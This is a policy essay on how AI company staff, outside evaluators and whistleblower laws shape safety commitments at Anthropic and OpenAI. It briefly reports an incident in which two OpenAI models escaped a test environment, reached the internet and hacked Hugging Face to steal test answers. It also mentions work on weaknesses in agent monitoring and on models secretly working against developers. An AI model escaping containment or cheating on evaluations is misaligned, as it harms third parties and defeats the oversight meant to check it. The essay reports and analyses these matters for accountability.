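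That doesn't rule out their influence, because a leader who expects a revolt may avoid provoking one. Amodei's memo told employees that Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had kept to its "red lines". This suggests he thought they cared about the limits, though he would have wanted to reassure them anyway, since the company had just lost a major customer. Somebody leaked the memo to the press, and the government later cited it in court as evidence against Anthropic. A message meant to keep an internal constituency loyal can therefore damage relations with an outside party.

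Buckles's basic model does not easily explain Anthropic's refusal. In that model, what a leader must be offered to give in is proportional to her net gain from fighting, z − c, where z is what she can win and c is what she loses by fighting. If the threatened punishment makes c larger than z, the required offer becomes negative, and she would give in for nothing, however strong her activist base.

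Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. A company suing the government has a reason to overestimate its losses, but the government didn't rebut these figures. On revenue alone, Anthropic should have accepted the government's terms. Its leaders may have expected to win in court, or they may have valued the limits for their own sake. Staff could also have affected the decision if enough of them would have resigned to damage the company, a possibility the model leaves out.

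The letter did not stop OpenAI from making a deal. It had just over 200 signatures the evening before OpenAI announced the deal, and many of the rest may have come too late to matter. Staff pressure may still have affected the terms. To find out, we would need to compare drafts of the contract from before and after the letter. Even if the later drafts had more safeguards, OpenAI's leaders might have wanted them for their own reasons.

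The letter's wording suggests that employees were partly supporting positions their leaders already held. They asked the companies to "continue to refuse", which implies they thought the companies were already refusing. Dean had voiced support for Anthropic's position before Google's AI staff wrote to him. In 2018, by contrast, Google's employees opposed a contract their leaders had already accepted, so their influence is much easier to identify.

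Employees also tried to help Anthropic in court. Lin cited a brief by 38 people working in AI, who argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. She used it to support a point the government had not disputed, so the brief probably made little difference to the result. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the Washington case too, but Anthropic lost there.

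### The government's case

The government argues that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer argues this in more measured terms in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

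The same reasoning applies more strongly to employees. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they have no say over who works at an AI company. If a few hundred engineers could stop a lawful programme by threatening to resign, they would have a power over defence policy that ordinary citizens don't have.

Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had informed the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Even if Anthropic meant this as flexibility, a commander could hardly rely on a supplier answering the phone. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy. That policy was only a contract term, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and couldn't see how the military used its models.

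Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the May hearing in Washington. This fear is more reasonable when a company has an active internal constituency, because a company whose employees can win one limit might add another during a war. The Pentagon had already lost Google as a supplier on Project Maven after a staff protest.

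This argument is much stronger against limits that appear after the military has come to depend on a product than against limits the military accepted from the start. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's limits for about two years and had given the company a top-secret clearance during that time. It could also have stopped buying Claude. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but objected to its sweeping penalties against one that had refused its terms. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, argued that a company doesn't become a supply chain risk under the law by openly enforcing its own limits.

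Michael replies that choosing another supplier doesn't solve the problem. He told CNBC that the Pentagon's contractors build weapons, so they can't use Claude for their work if Anthropic forbids weapons development. That could justify keeping Claude out of those contracts, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth also banned contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

A rule allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves open who decides what is allowed when the law is unclear or out of date. In practice, the executive branch would often decide, and although it is elected, it is also the customer. If Amodei is right that existing law doesn't address what AI can do with data about Americans, Congress hasn't yet decided the question he and the Pentagon were arguing about. If Congress legislated on it, a company that refused to follow the law would have a much weaker case.

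Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare rests partly on the judgement that current models are not reliable enough, which some military experts share. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, said in February 2026 that no large language model "in its current form" should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon. This reason will weaken as models become more reliable, whereas the concern about surveillance will grow as they become more capable. If Anthropic's leaders decide that a model is reliable enough to control weapons, they could present dropping the limit as a response to new information. Employees who supported the limit on moral grounds might still see a broken promise.

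## AI companies' safety pledges and outside evaluators

A promise with a number in it should be easier for staff to check than a vague one. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, so this was in effect a research budget.

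### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in the same week. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups, a process it had begun weeks earlier (Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024)).

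Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, added that OpenAI could delay releasing a new model if it hadn't met their safety standards. That August, Altman repeated OpenAI's pledge after Leike had said the company hadn't kept it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing power to one line of research. Altman now promised at least 20% of its computing resources to safety in general, and OpenAI could decide what counted as safety. The 2023 promise also had a loophole, because if OpenAI's total computing power grew fivefold, the promised amount would fall from 20% of the total to 4%. Once the team had gone, no group inside OpenAI had a claim to the budget or much reason to add up what the team had received.

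Leike's departure is a fairly clear case of exit after an unkept promise, although the shortage of computing power was only one of his complaints. Sutskever's reasons are less clear, since he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier. OpenAI publicly offered reassurance within days of their departures, but no outsider gained the right to check how much computing power safety work received. Leike then joined Anthropic, which strengthened the constituency for safety at a competitor.

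Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams, and all three companies argued that the work does more good across an organisation than in a single team. That may be true of research, but staff who no longer share a manager or a budget will find it harder to notice that a promise to their group has lapsed and to object together.

### Anthropic's changes to its scaling policy

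Anthropic has revised its main safety promise several times without losing a whole team. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and requires stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic originally promised to define ASL-4 by the time it had a model at ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy by then contained general thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had promised.

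An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of past versions, but the page's own summary of changes didn't mention it. An employee who wanted to hold the company to its original promise would have had to compare the documents closely.

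In February 2026 Anthropic made a bigger change, dropping its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve little while less careful competitors carried on. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review.

Anthropic had therefore replaced a promise to act with a promise to explain itself. The new promise did give outsiders explanations they could review. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part of the February risk report about AI automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about overall risk.

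There is little public evidence of how Anthropic's staff reacted to these revisions. In the experiments on broken threats, people largely forgave a leader who explained a reversal, so staff may have accepted the company's reasons. But the 2026 explanation was hard for anyone to check because it depended on what competitors would do if Anthropic stopped. Staff may also have objected privately. By September 2026, at least some of them were complaining to one another in group chats about the dangers of AI.

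### The July statement and a resignation

Those complaints grew after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

On 28 July employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

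In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 early signatories and quoted a breakdown by company. The percentages in that breakdown are approximate because they are based on LinkedIn headcounts.

| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's total later reached 394, just under 4% of its staff based on the same headcount. These were small minorities, but they included many senior researchers.

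OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which makes it weak evidence of pressure from employees. Their leaders could easily agree to it, because the request was addressed to the US government and signing did not require them to change anything at their own companies. Nolan reports a serious reason for addressing the government, which is that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors.

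On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times article in The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying. It's just public-facing now." Six people told the newspaper that some AI workers had begun urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place, and others formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

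Coxon described a gradual build-up of worry, made worse by incidents like the Hugging Face hack, until "eventually it kind of snapped". Unlike Leike, he did not say he was leaving over a particular broken commitment. His case shows how one resignation can turn private agreement into public objection. For a few days in September, his resignation post served the same function as the court in Myerson's model, because people who had assumed that speaking up would look alarmist saw a colleague do it and heard others approve.

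### The promise of employee-like access

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In it, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training processes. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

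Altman agreed the same day that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea, and said OpenAI would have them too (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to independent assessments. The accord contains no clear instructions on how to carry out the assessments, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

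Coxon's resignation may not have produced the pledges. Amodei gave two other reasons, the growing use of AI to build better AI and the Hugging Face incident. The incident alarmed staff and executives, so it could have caused both the resignation and the essay. Anthropic was also already moving in this direction, since METR had begun working with the company's internal data on 12 August, almost a month before Coxon left.

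There were also commercial motives. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares, and a leading company can gain from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Coxon's resignation had helped make the public receptive. I think the resignation probably affected when Amodei made the promise, and perhaps how publicly, more than whether he favoured outside evaluators.

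Altman's quick agreement is easier to connect to employees, though still indirectly. He said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and he had told staff at a meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. AI companies also compete for the same researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about their reason. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

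If Amodei is right, people who don't yet work for a company can be part of its internal constituency. This would also qualify one of Gehlbach's results, since good outside jobs could improve a company's conduct even if nobody inside it organised. But Amodei is describing his own strategy, and he doesn't say how many rivals adopted a practice and kept it up.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't monitor. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases,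 which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). It has not published details.

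The researchers say these reasons were pretexts. Korbak says a manager told him verbally that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

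Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe it in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the committee that can stop a release. They say Wang was given access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to the press.

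Both sides' accounts are incomplete. The researchers have given specific explanations that OpenAI could contradict, which counts in their favour, but they can answer only the accusations they have heard. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without harming someone's privacy or revealing a secret. But an employer that wanted to get rid of critics could say the same thing, so OpenAI's statement alone can't settle the matter.

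A plan to cut METR off would not explain Wang's dismissal very well, since the accusation against her was about email. A wish to silence critics could explain all three dismissals, because each person had publicly expressed alarm about AI. So could a genuine investigation into how staff handled confidential information. It would help to know whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches by product staff as harshly, and to see its policies. The company calls them clear, but the researchers say it was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work.

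The dismissals could discourage other staff even if they were justified, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside organisations, keep its promise on evaluators and ensure that its models can still be monitored. A research leader replied in a staff memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

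### What the evaluators received

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give the outside evaluator METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. It gives other evaluators less access, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish.

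OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of a particular kind, and Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. The details quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that each project is limited in scope. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed.

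The table compares the terms for Apollo with METR's two kinds of work at Anthropic.

| | METR's study of how fast Anthropic is progressing | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 11 weeks, from August to October | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | About 15 interviews, with some sensitive topics excluded | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
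| Control over publication | Anthropic could redact anything | Anthropic can redact narrow categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the company's evaluators can read Slack, where employees talk to one another (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

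I think Mowshowitz makes the most important criticism, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also published in November, contains several such commitments. The company says it now requires a safety case and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Evaluators who study one training run may learn a lot about the model without finding out whether a manager skipped the review.

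OpenAI has kept working with METR, though it has limited what that work covers. The researchers' worst fear had been that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end the relationship. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. METR is also among the four evaluators chosen in November.

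### METR's November reports on Anthropic

On 5 November METR published two reports on Anthropic. In one, it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explained most of the increase.

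In the other report, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider who relied on the public version would have been misled on an important point, whether or not anyone intended it.

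Anthropic redacted the public version of a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, but not what it contained. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

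These redactions don't show that Anthropic broke its September pledge. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the study had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR's embedded team has better terms on paper, but those terms will be tested when the team wants to publish something damaging and Anthropic has to decide how strictly to interpret "narrowly defined".

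Anthropic's conduct may already have changed in one respect. Its scaling policy adds requirements once AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress, or once the company expects this to happen. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

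METR may have forced the disclosure, but Anthropic had other reasons to make it. McCandlish had already said that the company would soon report on its compliance with the policy, and a company about to sell shares can get into serious legal trouble if it leaves out important facts.

### Why evaluators need people inside

An evaluator with access to every document can still miss the important ones. Suppose 20 of a company's 10,000 test records show that somebody skipped a required check. An evaluator who reads 100 records at random has about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If an employee directs her to 500 records that include all 20, and she reads 100 of those at random, the chance rises to about 99%.

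The Hugging Face investigators faced this problem on a much larger scale. They had two days at OpenAI at first, then six in total, and there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). Someone like Korbak, who knew both the systems and the investigators, could presumably save them a lot of time.

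METR's study of Anthropic also depended on insiders. METR worked most closely with two employees who it believed knew the most in the company about how to measure the acceleration. Its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information. Less helpful contacts could have led METR to a different conclusion without telling it anything false.

Contacts chosen by the company can explain how a system works, but to discover what management would prefer to hide, evaluators need to hear from people management didn't choose. Under Apollo's terms, an unapproved employee who approaches the evaluators can't have a substantive conversation with them before OpenAI knows about it. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm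 something.

These rules matter more after the dismissals. For example, a hypothetical engineer would lose $4 million in shares if she lost her job. If she thinks a frank conversation carries a 2% risk of dismissal, its expected cost to her is $80,000. Nobody is offering her a comparable sum to talk, so she would have to care a lot about the promise to do it. A clear rule allowing such conversations would cost the company nothing and could reduce the risk almost to zero, provided she believed it.

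### What a company may reasonably keep secret

Companies have good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Some information would help criminals misuse or steal a model. Other information would help competitors, and evaluators often work with several companies at once. According to Reuters, in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

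Evaluators can also be hacked, so a company that gives them access to its most valuable secrets depends on their security as well as their honesty. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and had separately probed its systems, although METR believed they hadn't reached any sensitive information.

McCandlish defended the redactions on safety grounds as well as to protect trade secrets, arguing that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would give other developers "a roadmap" and worsen the risks METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, and it is strongest for the evidence outsiders most need to judge the company. McCandlish acknowledged that it also suits Anthropic commercially.

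The company under review decides what is too sensitive to publish. One solution to this problem would be to show the full report to people who have no stake in a rival company and can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report. Anthropic's trustees would also be suitable readers.

Evaluators also have their own interests. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It had recently raised around $71 million in funding commitments, so it could probably pay for the use itself. It couldn't replace the access, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back. Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an overseer because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work.

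### Whether staff explain the difference between the companies

Anthropic has so far come closer to keeping its September promise than OpenAI has, and a much larger share of its staff signed the July statement. This is consistent with the idea that strong internal support should make a leader more likely to keep a promise, but the two companies differ in many other ways. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators himself and would have looked foolish if he had backed out, while Altman had agreed to someone else's idea. OpenAI also had more to fear from inspection. In the week OpenAI announced its evaluators, California sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

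OpenAI seems to have wanted narrow terms before it dismissed the three researchers. Balesni says that in the week he left, outside auditors were already negotiating over small improvements in access that sounded nowhere near what Altman had promised. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict control over publication, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. The dismissals may have removed people who would have argued for better terms, or they may have made no difference to the terms.

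There is also no good evidence that staff persuaded Anthropic to soften. METR could have refused to lend its name to a weak arrangement. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for independent evaluations and protection for evaluators, but they published it on 8 October, after the change, so it cannot explain it. Anthropic disputes part of Reuters' account. It says it has made clear to evaluators it has worked with before, in their current talks, that they control their own conclusions and what they publish.

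OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more access to models and information about how test results affect release decisions. By then it should be easier to tell, especially from the terms for talking to staff, whether OpenAI's first agreements were a cautious start, as the company says, or a permanent substitute for what Altman promised.

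## Contracts and laws that silence or protect staff

An employee has to work out what her contracts forbid, and whether any law overrides them, before she tells an evaluator or a regulator about a broken promise. Until May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who spoke up could have lost all the shares she had earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In May 2024 he explained on his website that he had given up the equity so he could openly criticise the company, Quartz reports. After press coverage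 and staff protests, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements (The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*).

These agreements were cheaper for OpenAI than bribes, which would have cost more with each extra witness. The company was threatening to take back shares people already owned, so it paid nothing for their silence and could make the same threat to everyone who left. The ban lasted for life, so selling the shares would not have ended it.

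OpenAI withdrew the ban on criticism but kept its confidentiality rules. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, credited the company for the change but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". That August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about a complaint that whistleblowers had made to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Grassley (2024) quoted their allegation that OpenAI used "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements. The whistleblowers said these agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive whistleblower rewards. Such a waiver would stop a regulator from offering employees more money for their evidence than the company would pay for their silence. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make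 legally protected disclosures (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*).

### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

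That October, OpenAI first published its internal policy on raising concerns. Under that version, OpenAI (2024) referred complaints about business decisions, such as a product launch, to the teams responsible for them. In a longer version from January 2026, OpenAI (2026) made AI safety a separate category and listed failure to follow the company's safety framework as something staff should report. The table compares the 2026 version with the letter's four requests.

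| What the letter asked for | What OpenAI's 2026 policy offers |
|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism about risks, and no loss of vested equity for such criticism | A ban on retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith, with no mention of such agreements or of equity |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | An anonymous line run by the company's compliance team, and freedom to contact authorities without telling OpenAI, but no independent organisation |
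| Freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets are safe | Encouragement of internal debate, but no promise to protect public statements |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Leaks to the media count as misconduct, though an appendix notes that EU law may protect some public disclosures |

The policy also has two procedures for handling reports. OpenAI investigates intentional violations of a safety policy as misconduct. If an employee raises an "AI safety concern", the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which the policy says is not a formal investigation. An engineer who finds that a required test never happened may not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose, so she may not know which procedure her report will get.

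The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company staff, had reviewed OpenAI's earlier policy and made 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly met eight of them, and considered it the most comprehensive policy any leading AI company had published. But AIWI doubted that staff could enforce it. American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss people at will, so a promise not to retaliate may add nothing to what the law already requires. If so, employees who rely on the policy are in the same position as an outside overseer who relies on a voluntary pledge.

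Other companies have published less. Four said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that they protect staff who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if the staff aren't certain. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies in January 2026, so outsiders could not check them.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature gave staff stronger rights in SB 53, a law on advanced AI that the governor signed in September 2025. The law covers companies that train the largest models, but some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

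California already protected employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about whether it has done so. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Secretly breaching a published safety policy is therefore now illegal, and the existing protection covers any employee who reports it.

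A smaller group can also report dangers even when no law has been broken. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be catastrophic, meaning a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, not counting a fall in share value.

The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, objects that staff can't easily calculate whether a new kind of risk meets this threshold. It adds that New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. SB 53 could also be read to cover everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. It leaves out contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

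The law protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators, so an employee who took evidence of a catastrophic risk to METR would be less protected than one who took it to the attorney general. This difference has mattered more since OpenAI's October dismissals.

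Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Anyone accused of wrongdoing does not see the report about them. At Anthropic, the quarterly sharing should put employees' concerns before directors elected by the trust, even if management would prefer otherwise. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, though the company may provide both in practice.

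If a company punishes a covered employee, she only has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. These standards of proof could decide cases in which outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. Such concerns would not normally meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, so a similar rule would probably help her only if she had reported a violation of some law.

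The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more, since the court can award damages and order it to stop retaliating.

No public count shows how often staff have used the law. California exempts their reports from public records requests, and the attorney general's annual summaries don't begin until 2027. Even then, a low number could mean either that staff had few concerns or that they were reluctant to report them.

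### When breaking a promise is legal

SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training in February 2026, an employee who thought the change was reckless could have objected internally or resigned, but she would have had no violation to report if the company had properly published the revision.

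Many promises are not in a framework. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power and both companies' promises to give evaluators employee-like access were public announcements. Breaking one might make the earlier statement misleading. But a promise that a leader meant at the time doesn't become false because the company later changed its plans, and SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

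The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes that employers should not be allowed to stop staff from telling the government about anything that violates the company's public commitments. Staff could safely report a broken commitment even though breaking it would remain legal. This would make specific promises riskier for leaders, who might respond by making vaguer ones.

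### Federal and European rules

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. Federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who, before the Hugging Face hack, warned the government that a model could break out of its test environment. They conclude it is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

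Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. He introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley's bill offers whistleblowers no rewards. Koch, who co-wrote the article with Sayidali, leads AIWI and campaigns for stronger protections, but the article still identifies gaps in the bill.

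A different bill, the FRONTIER Act, could take protections away. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, and its sponsor hoped in September to have a combined package ready for a vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress overrode California's SB 53 without adopting something like Grassley's bill, staff there could lose their right to report dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

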